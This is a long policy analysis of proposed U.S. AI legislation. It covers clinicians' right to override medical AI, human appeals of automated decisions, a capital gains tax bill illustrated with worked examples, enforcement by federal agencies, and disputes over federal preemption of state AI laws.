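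It is hard to know how often clinicians are unable to override AI. In a survey of 1,042 nurses, 24 percent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were bad for patients, and 31 percent of those, or about 7 percent of everyone surveyed, said they weren't allowed to override it. The survey came from National Nurses United, a union that supports a legal right to override.

### What if an insurer's software denies care?

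Suppose an insurer's software recommends paying for 14 days in a nursing home, and the patient's doctor thinks she needs 21. Under Markey's bill, a nurse who reviews claims for the insurer could approve the extra week, and the insurer could not punish the nurse for it. The patient's doctor could not override the decision, because he doesn't work for the insurer.

The patient would get no new right to appeal and no notice that software was involved. The bill also doesn't clearly require a person to look at each denial. It protects professionals' judgment on the job, but an insurer might argue that the bill allows software to deny a claim without anyone assigned to review it.

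Other laws are stricter on this point. Since 2025, California has allowed only licensed professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary. A Massachusetts bill follows that model but would still let software assist, according to *An Act relative to the use of artificial intelligence*, from Senator Mike Moore's office. Federal rules also require a qualified professional to review such denials in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare.

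A person can sign off on a decision without really reviewing it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials over two months. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and did not use AI. Markey's bill sets no minimum review time and would not stop an insurer from giving reviewers more cases than they can read.

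Most insured patients can already appeal a denial, but few do. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed about 12 percent of denied requests for advance approval in Medicare Advantage, and insurers reversed about 82 percent of those, or roughly 10 of every 100 denials. These figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved, and people probably appeal their strongest cases. Still, requiring a careful human review before each denial would reach far more patients than appeals do.

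### How often are alerts and overrides right?

Early sepsis alerts at UC San Diego were wrong almost all the time, according to UC San Diego Health. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a medical records company, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. Their results work out as follows for every 1,000 stays:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
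| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

A nurse who ignored all 181 alerts would have been right 88 percent of the time, but 22 patients with sepsis would have needed someone to notice their illness another way. A nurse who acted on every alert would have responded to about seven false alarms for each real case. That would be reasonable if each alert led only to a blood test, but far too many if it led to a treatment that could fill a patient's lungs with fluid.

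According to Scientific American, Epic says its model improved outcomes in clinical studies and that a newer version performs better. False alarms remain a complaint. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in California, estimates that about half of his hospital's alerts are false. Staff still have to check each one, which takes them away from other sick patients. Kaiser says it tests its systems rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

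People stop paying attention to alerts after enough false alarms, a problem called alert fatigue. Karen Nanji and colleagues found in 2018 that hospital staff overrode 73 percent of medication alerts, and that about 60 percent of those overrides were appropriate. By that estimate, staff wrongly dismissed roughly 29 of every 100 alerts. Hospitals already let staff override many such alerts, so the bill would matter most where rules or managers discourage overrides.

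### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer over one's own judgment. In a 2025 randomized trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who got only correct advice scored 85 percent, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73 percent. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which suggests that the training in Markey's bill would not be enough.

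Hospital staff may also defer to the software because they don't understand it, and a right to override it won't help if they never suspect a mistake. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes a doctor who told coworkers to trust a sepsis alert because it was probably smarter than they were.

Trials with real patients are more encouraging. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* describes a randomized study of CONCERN, a warning system that uses patterns in nurses' charting, such as extra checks at night. The study covered nearly 60,000 patients, and results published in 2025 showed that those in units with the system had about a 36 percent lower risk of death. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, with final results in 2026, radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of breast cancers, compared with 73.8 percent under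 standard screening, without more false alarms.

People made the final decisions in both trials, so AI and human judgment can work well together. But neither trial compared staff who could override the system with staff who could not.

The strongest evidence against relying on overrides comes from studies that compared people, software and the two combined. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and to worsen results when the AI was better. In a study of bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90 percent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better, apparently because they made good use of information the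 algorithm lacked.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

AI systems have become much better at diagnosis since Beebe's alert. In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of a system called MAI-DxO. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains the method. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. The AI or a doctor chose which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis, while a separate language model provided answers from the case file.

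MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of these cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist doctors with reference materials and 22 percent for doctors without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent. The emergency result is more relevant to everyday decisions to overrule the AI, because doctors usually send the hardest cases to specialists. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) noted that the study did not include specialists working together.

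If doctors had overruled the AI in the hard cases whenever they disagreed with it, accuracy would have fallen from 83 percent to 36 percent. More selective overrides could lower or raise accuracy. For example, if a doctor overruled the AI in 20 of 100 cases, and the AI was right in 12 of them and the doctor in 4, accuracy would fall to 75 percent. If she overruled it in only 5 cases, and the AI was right in 1 and she was right in 3, accuracy would rise to 85 percent. The study did not test which example is closer to what doctors would do.

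The simulation also doesn't show how patients would fare, because the researchers scored diagnoses and not treatment. Every journal case had a real diagnosis, often a rare one, so those cases can't show how often the system would suspect a serious disease in someone with a cold. The information was also already in a file, whereas the nurse in Nevada had to look at the patient to see the catheter. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that would compare the system's assessments of real patients with doctors' independent assessments, but it has not announced a start date.

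### When could an override hurt someone?

An override is most likely to protect a patient when the clinician knows something the software doesn't, as Hart did, or when following the software could do serious harm. It is riskiest when the clinician has the same information as a more accurate system and overriding it delays treatment, but the bill treats all these situations alike.

The California Hospital Association raised this objection to a similar California bill, AB 2575. According to its *Bill Tracker*, a hospital could not have taken action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026, objecting that it would make the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Markey's bill would give the federal Labor Department much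 the same job. Newsom did sign AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment.

Markey's bill could also make dangerous overrides harder to find, because an employer could not share data on a particular person's overrides except with patients or in legal proceedings. The rule would prevent a hospital from ranking nurses by how often they follow the software. But if a nurse wrongly dismissed five sepsis alerts in a month, the hospital's safety reviewers should find out before a patient sued, and it is unclear whether giving them the data would count as sharing. An exception for confidential safety reviews would solve this problem. The bill could also require a quick second opinion on life-threatening alerts when someone is available to give one.

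Markey's bill is also weak on liability. CalMatters reports that AB 2575 would have stopped the developer or user of a system from escaping liability by blaming a clinician who failed to override it. Markey's bill has no such rule. A nurse could face a malpractice claim for overriding an alert, and the hospital could also blame her for following a bad alert.

### Appeals in hiring, housing and credit

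These findings suggest that an appeal to a human works best when the person appealing can add information the software didn't have. The Massachusetts tenant had her landlords' references, and the Amazon driver could have explained the locked gates. A reviewer who sees only the original score and application is more likely to approve the software's decision or replace it with a worse one. Markey's civil rights and workplace bills would be stronger if they required reviewers to consider new evidence and gave them the authority to act on it.

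Requiring only that a human be involved is a weaker protection. Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that Newsom signed SB 947, State Senator McNerney's second attempt, on September 30. The law bans relying solely on software, but a manager with automation bias could comply and still approve every recommendation.

Mistakes are also harder to discover outside medicine. A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a landlord never learns whether a rejected tenant would have paid the rent. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the people who hear appeals make better decisions than the software. A lender could get this information by approving a small random sample of the applicants its software rejects and seeing how many repay, though it would lose money on some of the loans.

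## Would the tax bill spread the gains from AI?

The Equal Tax Act would make some people who get rich from AI pay more tax, mainly when they sell their shares or die, but it would not direct any of that revenue to workers or communities that AI harms. Markey introduced it on March 17, 2026, with Bernie Sanders, Cory Booker and Jeff Merkley, according to the Office of Senator Ed Markey (2026), and Congress.wiki lists it as S. 4122. Representative Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, sponsors the House version.

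In the agenda, Senator Markey's office points to Anthropic and OpenAI, which were moving toward stock market listings at valuations of up to $1 trillion. The office promises the bill would make those who profit most from the AI boom "pay their fair share".

### What the bill would change

A long-term capital gain is the profit on an asset owned for more than a year. Federal law taxes these gains and most dividends at lower rates than wages. The U.S. Senate's *Equal Tax Act* would limit that advantage and three others.

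| Rule | Present law | Equal Tax Act |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term gains and most dividends | Top rate of 20% | Ordinary rates, up to 37%, on income above $1 million |
| Stepped-up basis, which resets an asset's taxable cost to its value at the owner's death | Heirs owe tax only on later growth | Owner's gain taxable at death or when she gives the asset away |
| Like-kind exchanges, in which an investor swaps one property for another | No tax until a later sale | At most $500,000 of untaxed gain a year and $1 million in a lifetime |
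| Pass-through deduction, for owners of partnerships and similar businesses | Up to 20% of business profit | Counts only the first $1 million of income |

The last two rules matter little for AI fortunes. Like-kind exchanges cover only real estate, and shareholders in corporations such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't get the pass-through deduction.

Both provisions also have drafting problems. The cap on exchanges exempts swaps between properties with "the same specific purpose", so a company could apparently keep exchanging data centers for other data centers. The new deduction formula would also affect people with incomes far below $1 million, because it subtracts all of their wages from income that the standard deduction has already reduced. For a couple with $100,000 in wages and $100,000 in business profit, the deduction would fall from $20,000 to about $13,600, raising their tax by roughly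 $1,400.

### A founder who sells $10 million of shares

Suppose the founder of an AI company has a taxable salary of $1 million and sells $10 million of shares. She has owned them for years and paid almost nothing for them, so the whole $10 million is gain. She also owes a 3.8 percent tax on investment income, which the bill would not change.

| | Present law | Equal Tax Act |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax on the gain | $2.00 million | $3.70 million |
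| Investment income tax | $0.38 million | $0.38 million |
| Total | $2.38 million | $4.08 million |
| What she keeps | $7.62 million | $5.92 million |

But she might owe nothing under either, because a separate tax break covers stock that founders and early investors get directly from a small company. For shares issued before July 5, 2025, it generally exempts at least $10 million of gain per company if the company had no more than $50 million in assets when it issued them and the owner has held them for more than five years. Markey's bill doesn't change the break. A founder who qualified and sold $100 million of shares would pay the higher rate on only $90 million.

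She could also avoid the higher rate by selling slowly. If she had no salary and sold $1 million of shares a year for ten years, all of her gains would be taxed at the lower rates.

### What if she keeps the shares?

If the founder never sells her shares, she owes no tax on them while she is alive, under either present law or the bill. She can still spend some of her wealth without owing tax by borrowing against the shares, because a loan isn't income.

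The bill would make borrowing more attractive during her life. If she sold to get $5 million in cash, she would owe about $1.6 million in tax under current law and about $3.4 million under the bill. A $5 million loan at an illustrative 6 percent costs $300,000 a year, so the tax on a sale equals about five years of interest under current law and more than eleven under the bill.

The big change would come when she died. Suppose the shares are still worth $10 million and she still owes the bank $5 million. Under present law, her heirs could sell half of the shares tax-free, repay the loan and keep $5 million. Under the bill, the first $1 million of gain would be exempt and the other $9 million taxable. At a rate of 40.8 percent, which includes the investment income tax, the tax would be about $3.7 million, leaving the heirs $1.3 million.

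Markey's office claims the bill would "disrupt" this strategy, which critics call "buy, borrow, die". "Disrupt" is a fair description, since the bill would end the tax-free inheritance but not the tax-free loans. A founder could postpone the tax further by leaving the shares to her spouse, or avoid it by leaving them to charity. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and the bill would not tax the gain on shares they donated.

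The bill would tax some gifts from people who aren't rich, because its $1 million exemption covers transfers at death but not gifts during life. Suppose a retired teacher gives her son shares worth $400,000 that she bought for $100,000. At present, nobody owes tax on the gain until he sells them. Under the bill, she would owe more than $40,000 right away, although her income is far below $1 million. Extending the exemption to gifts would fix this.

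### Is it really an AI bill?

The bill doesn't mention AI, and neither did Markey when he introduced it in March. Patriotic Millionaires' *The Equal Tax Act* presents the plan as a remedy for inequality in general. Under the bill, a family that sold a chain of car washes would pay the same rate as an AI founder.

The bill also wouldn't reach some of the largest owners of AI companies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation about 26 percent. Corporations already pay their ordinary rate on capital gains, and charities are mostly exempt. Microsoft's shareholders could owe more when they sold their shares, but only if their incomes exceeded $1 million.

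The revenue would go to the Treasury, and Congress could use it for any purpose. A customer service worker who lost her job to a chatbot would have no special claim to the money. If the bill raised $30 billion a year and Congress divided it equally among households, each would get roughly $220 a year.

### How much would it raise?

*Equal Tax Act*, a one-page summary from Senator Ed Markey's office, estimates that the bill would raise more than $300 billion over ten years, but doesn't name who made the estimate. The closest official estimate is for a similar plan from President Biden. The U.S. Treasury Department's *General Explanations of the Administration's Fiscal Year 2025 Revenue Proposals* estimated that his changes to capital gains taxes would raise $289 billion over ten years. Limits on like-kind exchanges would add $20 billion, according to Wamhoff's *Revenue-Raising Proposals in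 President Biden's Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Plan* (2024).

Markey's plan could raise more than Biden's because it exempts less than the $5 million of gains per person that Biden would have excluded. But the top ordinary rate was due to rise to 39.6 percent when the Treasury made its estimate, and Congress has since kept it at 37 percent, which could reduce the revenue. Markey's figure is plausible, but it isn't an official estimate of his bill.

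Taxing gains at death could raise even more without a large exemption. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that changing how the tax code values inherited assets would raise $536 billion over ten years, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Death and Retirement Tax Changes Could Add $723B in Revenue* (2024).

### Would investors stop selling?

People can choose when to sell their assets, so a higher tax on gains raises less revenue than it would if they sold as much as before. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, the percentage change in the gains people realize by selling divided by the percentage change in the tax rate. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent increase in the rate reduces realized gains by 5 percent.

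In the Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Tax Options* (2026), Jane Gravelle estimates a long-run elasticity of about 0.34 or lower. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which makes Congress's official tax estimates, appears to use about 0.68. Gravelle argues that this is too high because, in the long run, people can't realize more gains than they accumulate.

Suppose people with incomes above $1 million sell assets with $100 billion in gains each year. In a common model, the elasticity rises in proportion to the tax rate. If E is the elasticity at a 22 percent rate, raising the rate from 23.8 to 40.8 percent changes their gains to:

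$100 billion × e^(−(E ÷ 0.22) × 0.17)

| Assumption | Gains realized | Tax collected |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | $100 billion | $23.8 billion |
| Higher rate, no response | $100 billion | $40.8 billion |
| Higher rate, elasticity of 0.34 | $77 billion | $31.4 billion |
| Higher rate, elasticity of 0.68 | $59 billion | $24.1 billion |

With the official elasticity, the higher rate alone would raise almost nothing, so the bill's rule on death matters a great deal. Many people hold on to assets because the gain escapes income tax if they die before selling. They would have much less reason to wait if their estates owed the tax anyway. Gravelle likewise thinks the Joint Committee would probably have found that the rate increase in Biden's plan lost money by itself, but that taxing gains at death could greatly reduce sellers' response to the higher rate.

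Investors also rush to sell before a tax increase takes effect, as they did in 1986 and 2012. Markey's new rates would start in January 2027, which is no longer realistic. If a later Congress announced a new date in advance, AI founders could sell at the old rate before it arrived.

### The case for and against

Supporters argue that the tax code should not favor investors over workers. Markey's office compares the 20 percent rate on investments with the marginal rate of a teacher or nurse earning about $60,000. That comparison isn't quite fair. A single nurse with that salary is in the 12 percent income tax bracket. The nurse's rate reaches about 20 percent only if payroll taxes are included, and then the investor's additional 3.8 percent tax should be included too.

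The argument about inheritance is stronger. Holtzblatt's *Three Ways To Raise Revenues By Increasing Taxes on Capital Gains* cites an estimate that people worth more than $100 million hold $13.4 trillion in unrealized gains. A nurse who sells shares to pay for her retirement owes tax on any profit above the zero-rate bracket, while a billionaire's heirs can inherit a much larger gain on which nobody pays income tax.

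Opponents object that the bill would tax the same profit twice. The Tax Foundation's *Tax Capital Gains and Dividends at Ordinary Income Tax Rates* defends lower rates partly as compensation for double taxation, and warns that higher rates would discourage saving. If a company earns $100, it pays $21 in corporate tax and can pay out the other $79 as a dividend. Once a rich shareholder pays tax on that dividend, the total tax is about $40 now and would be about $53 under the bill, compared with roughly $41 on $100 of a high earner's salary.

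The economic damage from a moderate increase may be small, though. The Tax Foundation's *Raise the Top Tax Rate on Capital Gains and Dividends* estimates that a top rate of 30 percent would have almost no effect on the size of the economy and would raise $362.5 billion over ten years. Markey's rate would be higher but would apply to fewer people.

Large estates would owe both Markey's income tax and the existing estate tax. The estate tax takes 40 percent of wealth above $15 million per person, although many rich families use trusts to avoid much of it. On $100 million of founder's shares, the estate tax comes to $34 million. Markey's tax would bring the total to about $58 million, even if the estate deducted it before calculating the estate tax.

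Heirs might also have to sell a private company to pay the tax. The bill would let them pay over five years if the shares aren't publicly traded, while Biden's plan allowed 15. It would also exempt half of the gain above $1 million on qualifying family farms and business real estate. A gentler alternative would tax heirs only when they sold, on the gain since the original owner bought the asset. That would raise $230 billion over ten years, compared with $570 billion for taxing gains at death, according to *CBO's Revenue Savings Options* from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget.

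Holtzblatt's colleagues at the Tax Policy Center propose keeping the 23.8 percent rate during life and charging up to 40.8 percent at death. The founder would then save money by selling before she died, whereas Markey's bill would charge her the same top rate either way. Their proposal fits the evidence on investors better, and it would still collect tax from people who never sell.

### Other ways to share the gains

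Two other plans would tax the founder before she sold or died. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Representative Steve Cohen would tax billionaires' gains every year. Sanders's Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act would tax wealth above $1 billion at 5 percent a year and raise about $4.4 trillion, according to Demos' *Taxes Explained* (2026).

If a founder's shares rose in value from $10 billion to $12 billion in a year and she sold nothing, she would owe nothing under Markey's bill. She would owe about $476 million under Wyden's, at today's top rate on gains, and $550 million under Sanders's. Wyden's and Sanders's plans would raise harder questions than Markey's about how to value private companies and whether the Constitution allows the tax.

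Other proposals target AI directly. In September 2025, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed an AI Horizon Fund, through which AI companies would help pay for worker training and infrastructure. A month later, Sanders called for a "robot tax" on large corporations, with the money going to workers harmed by AI.

Either would connect the money to the harm more directly than the Equal Tax Act. But a robot tax requires someone to decide what counts as a robot. If a bank buys software that lets 60 people do the work of 100, the government would also have to determine whether the software, a reorganization or a fall in business eliminated the other 40 jobs. A tax on capital gains avoids that problem because the government needs to know only the price of the shares and what the owner paid for them.

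## Who would enforce the bills, and would state AI laws survive?

Markey's bills would divide enforcement among at least six federal agencies. Several would also let state attorneys general or private citizens sue. Those provisions have become more important since June 2026, when the Supreme Court allowed the president to fire FTC commissioners for any reason. As far as is known, none of Markey's bills would broadly override state AI laws, but the White House wants Congress to do so.

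### Enforcement, bill by bill

The table uses House texts for three of the bills: the No Robot Bosses Act from Representative Bonamici's office (2025), the Stop Spying Bosses Act from the U.S. House of Representatives, and the Lawyers' Committee's *AI Civil Rights Act Text* (2025). The Senate versions may differ. The two Senate worker bills probably also allow private lawsuits. In the announcement from Senator Markey's office, an ACLU lawyer praised workers' ability under the bills to "hold employers accountable in court."

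| Bill | Federal agency | State attorneys general | Private lawsuits | Penalties or damages | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Robot Bosses Act | Labor Department | Can sue | Workers and unions | Up to three times the losses, plus $5,000 to $20,000 per violation | Stays in force |
| Stop Spying Bosses Act | Labor Department | Can sue | Workers; unions for some violations | At least twice the losses, plus $5,000 to $20,000 for most violations | Stays in force |
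| Warehouse Worker Protection Act | Labor Department | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | FTC | Could sue under the March text | Removed in committee, according to EPIC | FTC penalties | Unconfirmed |
| COPPA 2.0 (Senate) | FTC | Can sue | No | FTC penalties | Overrides only conflicting laws |
| AI Civil Rights Act | FTC | Can sue | Anyone alleging a violation | $15,000 per violation, or more for large companies or large losses | Stays in force |
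| Eliminating BIAS Act | Each agency's civil rights office | No | No | None | Not affected |
| Right to Override Act | Labor Department | Unconfirmed | Health care workers | Fines up to $76,987 per violation, more for repeats; damages in lawsuits | Unconfirmed |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | EPA | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Optional fines for reports six months late | Unconfirmed |
| Data center draft | FCC and FERC | No role | No | Fines, with no amounts set | FCC certificate leaves state and local rules in force; no such clause for the FERC rules |
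| Equal Tax Act | IRS | No | No | Ordinary tax penalties | Not affected |

The AI Civil Rights Act has the harshest penalties. A state could seek $15,000 per violation or 4 percent of the company's average yearly revenue over the previous three years, whichever is greater, even for a minor violation. If the supermarket chain that uses biased hiring software averaged $8 billion a year in revenue, and its notice to applicants were 510 words long, ten more than the bill allows, the penalty under a literal reading would be $320 million. A court would probably avoid that result, but Congress could fix the problem by making 4 percent the maximum.

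In a private lawsuit, a court could award $15,000 per violation or three times the person's losses, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages. If the chain's software unlawfully turned down 220 Black applicants and the court counted one violation for each, the applicants could receive $3.3 million in total, even if none could prove they would have been hired. That gives lawyers a reason to take cases in which each person lost little.

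The AI Civil Rights Act and both workplace bills would also stop companies from using contracts signed before a dispute to force people into private arbitration or keep them from suing as a group. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to unions, estimated in 2018 that more than half of nonunion private-sector workers had signed arbitration agreements. Without this rule, many workers could not take their claims to court, even though the bills would give them a right to sue.

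Unlike the AI Civil Rights Act, the workplace bills would bar a state from filing its own case against an employer while the Labor Department was suing that employer over the same violation. The state could join the federal case but would not control it. A department that wanted to go easy on an employer could therefore file a weak case and keep a stronger one out of court for years.

Neighbors of a data center would have much less power than workers. Under the draft from Senator Markey's office, neighbors could comment on the center every two years but could not sue its owner for violating the FCC certificate. The general law on agency decisions would probably let them challenge the FCC's decision to issue the certificate, but they would have few ways to make the FCC act if it later ignored violations.

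### Could the FTC do all this work?

The FTC had about 1,300 employees in 2024, and its chairman told Congress in 2025 that he planned to cut the staff to about 1,100. FTC employees handle mergers and monopolies as well as fraud, privacy and false advertising.

The AI Civil Rights Act alone would give them a long list of new tasks. Besides writing the rules on appeals, opt-outs and preliminary evaluations, the FTC would have to:

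- write a model for the 500-word notice
- report within 18 months on whether companies could explain their algorithms' decisions
- explain the law online in the ten most widely spoken languages within 90 days
- publish a yearly report on companies' evaluations
- build a searchable public database of the evaluations, and normally add each new one within 30 days

Reading the evaluations could take most of the staff's time. If companies filed 20,000 a year and each took two hours to read, the FTC would need about 22 full-time employees for the work. At 20 hours each, a more realistic figure for checking an auditor's statistics, it would need about 220. The FTC would also have to remove personal data before publishing anything.

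The bill would let the FTC hire up to 500 more people for this work, which would increase its staff of 1,100 by about 45 percent. That could be enough if Congress funded the positions, but the bill only authorizes "such sums as may be necessary". The FTC would have to hire specialists while writing the rules, and the companies' duties would already be in force.

The bill would also extend the FTC's authority to banks, airlines, telephone companies and nonprofits, which the agency mostly can't regulate now. This makes sense for a law about loans and hospital care, but bank regulators, unlike the FTC, already have examiners who know how lenders work. The bill would give the FTC 180 days to agree with other agencies on who handles which cases.

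Congress could reduce the FTC's work by writing more of the rules into the law, as the August text of the Youth AI Privacy Act does. It could directly guarantee an appeal to a human for hiring, housing and credit decisions, and leave only the less common cases to the FTC.

### The FCC and the Labor Department

The FCC has some experience with environmental reviews because it licenses radio towers, which can kill birds or damage historic sites. But companies do most of that work themselves, and data centers raise issues that towers don't, such as water use and regional electricity prices. The FCC employs mainly lawyers, engineers and economists who work on communications. To judge data centers itself, it would have to hire hydrologists and experts in air pollution and noise.

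Markey's draft gives the FCC no money for data center reviews. All of the $850 million a year in Title I would go to the EPA. The FCC covers its regular budget with fees from the companies it regulates, so unless Congress changed the fees, broadcasters and telephone companies could end up paying for the reviews.

Because the FCC would review each data center every two years, reviews would soon outnumber applications. If it approved 200 centers a year, it would have 200 applications and 400 reviews in the fifth year, each covering all nine kinds of impact. Reviewing only the centers with complaints or high water and power use would save much of that work.

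Part of the problem at the Labor Department is duplication. The House version of the No Robot Bosses Act would create a Technology and Worker Protection Division, and the Stop Spying Bosses Act would create a Worker Protection and Technology Division, each with its own administrator and advisory boards. If both bills passed, an employer that used tracking data to fire a driver could face two investigations by the same department. The sponsors presumably don't intend this, and a single division could enforce both laws.

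That division would need to hire people who can inspect software. Under the House text of the Stop Spying Bosses Act, it could pay them no more than roughly $185,000, far below what leading AI companies pay engineers. The department's existing wage investigators could not easily fill the gap, since there were about 730 of them in 2024, or one for every 225,000 workers.

### What did the Supreme Court decide about the FTC?

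Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent of the president. It normally has five commissioners, three from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. A president could fire them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, reasoning that commissioners did work like that of judges and legislators, as Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) explains.

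In March 2025, President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners on the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Slaughter's termination letter, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, called her service inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He didn't accuse her of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower court, but on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the firing was lawful, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

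According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026), the decision also covers the heads of other agencies that exercise executive power, which would include FERC. It changes less at the FCC, whose commissioners had no explicit legal protection from removal. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, had already told senators in December 2025 that the agency was not independent. The president has always been able to fire the EPA administrator and the labor secretary.

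The decision may change the FTC less in practice than in law. Weil says the White House already had a lot of influence over the agency's enforcement and rules. The old protection may still have given commissioners from the other party a voice. Two dissenting commissioners could not have outvoted three others, but they could have told Congress and the public that the majority was ignoring a law.

### What could a hostile administration do to Markey's rules?

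If the AI Civil Rights Act became law in January 2027, the appeals rule would be due in January 2029, the month President Trump leaves office. If his FTC opposed the rule, the agency could miss the deadline. Civil rights groups could ask a court to order the FTC to act, but the next administration might be in office before the case ended.

The FTC could also meet the deadline with a weak rule. For example, it might require an appeal option only when an algorithm ends someone's government benefits. A court can strike down a rule that violates the law, but the bill gives the FTC so much discretion that many narrow rules would probably survive.

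A later FTC could repeal even a strong rule. It would first have to publish its reasons and take public comments, which often takes more than a year, and opponents of the repeal could sue. It could also leave the rule in place and bring no cases, and courts rarely force an agency to bring them.

The president's control could also strengthen enforcement, because a president who supported Markey's bills could quickly appoint commissioners who would enforce them. Companies might then face strict enforcement for four years and almost none for the next four, which is bad for them as well as for the people the law protects.

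Trump's FTC has shown interest in protecting children. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to explain how they protect minors who use companion chatbots. But Trump has told agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, so the AI Civil Rights Act would depend much more on states and private lawsuits for enforcement. The committee removed parents' right to sue from the Youth AI Privacy Act, which matters less now than it would under a president who didn't care about protecting children from chatbots.

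### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

States have passed most U.S. AI laws. In 2025, lawmakers in all 50 states introduced AI bills, and 38 states adopted roughly 100 measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, partly so it could pass under budget reconciliation.

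On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws. Markey led the amendment with Maria Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). Not all 99 senators opposed the idea. Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed and it was clear he would lose. Still, the vote showed that a ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them could not pass.

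Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed.

### The executive order and the White House framework

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of these laws. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money.

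The order also directed the FTC to explain when state laws that force AI systems to change truthful answers conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices, and the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state laws. Under Markey's plans, both agencies would enforce new AI laws alongside the states.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress can, and so can an agency if Congress has given it that power. A court can block a state law that violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Until Congress, an agency or a court acts, companies have to obey the state law.

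Later that month, Markey introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act, which is not among the agenda's eleven bills. It would prohibit the administration from carrying out the order, but companies could still challenge state laws, and a later Congress could still override those laws. Trump would almost certainly veto the bill.

Senator Markey's office also writes in the agenda that he assembled a coalition "to defeat these efforts", meaning both the moratorium and the order. The moratorium was defeated, but Trump signed the order, and Congress has not passed Markey's bill to block it.

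On March 20, 2026, the White House released a legislative framework that asks Congress to override state AI laws that place undue burdens on companies. The framework would bar states from regulating how companies develop AI or punishing a developer for a user's crimes. States would keep general laws against fraud and harm to children, zoning powers over data centers, and rules for their own use of AI. Senator Markey's office called the plan a way of "continuing to repay Big Tech's campaign donations".

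The framework is more moderate than the ten-year moratorium because it includes some federal protections, such as those for children. But it would probably weaken state rules on hiring and lending algorithms, which Markey's AI Civil Rights Act would leave in place.

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed the framework or Markey's bill. States have kept legislating. In September, California's governor signed laws on AI in the workplace and on clinicians' judgment.

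### One national rule or fifty experiments?

The best argument for a national rule is that software crosses state borders easily. A company that sells hiring software in 20 states might have to write 20 assessments using different definitions of a "consequential decision". If the first cost $20,000 and each of the others $4,000, the total would be $96,000. A large vendor could easily afford that, but a company with five employees might not. A strict law in a big state can also become the national rule in practice, even though people in other states never voted for it.

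The argument is stronger for testing AI models than for state rules on renting apartments or treating patients. It would be wasteful for every state to test the same model for dangerous abilities, whereas landlords and hospitals already follow local law.

Supporters of state laws answer that Congress rarely passes technology laws, and that even COPPA 2.0 is stuck between the two chambers. If states had to wait for Congress, people might have no protection for years. States can also try different approaches and learn from one another.

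They often learn less than this argument assumes. New York City's audit law and the state warehouse laws have so far produced little evidence of whether they work. Someone has to measure the results, and Congress could pay for that research without overriding any state law.

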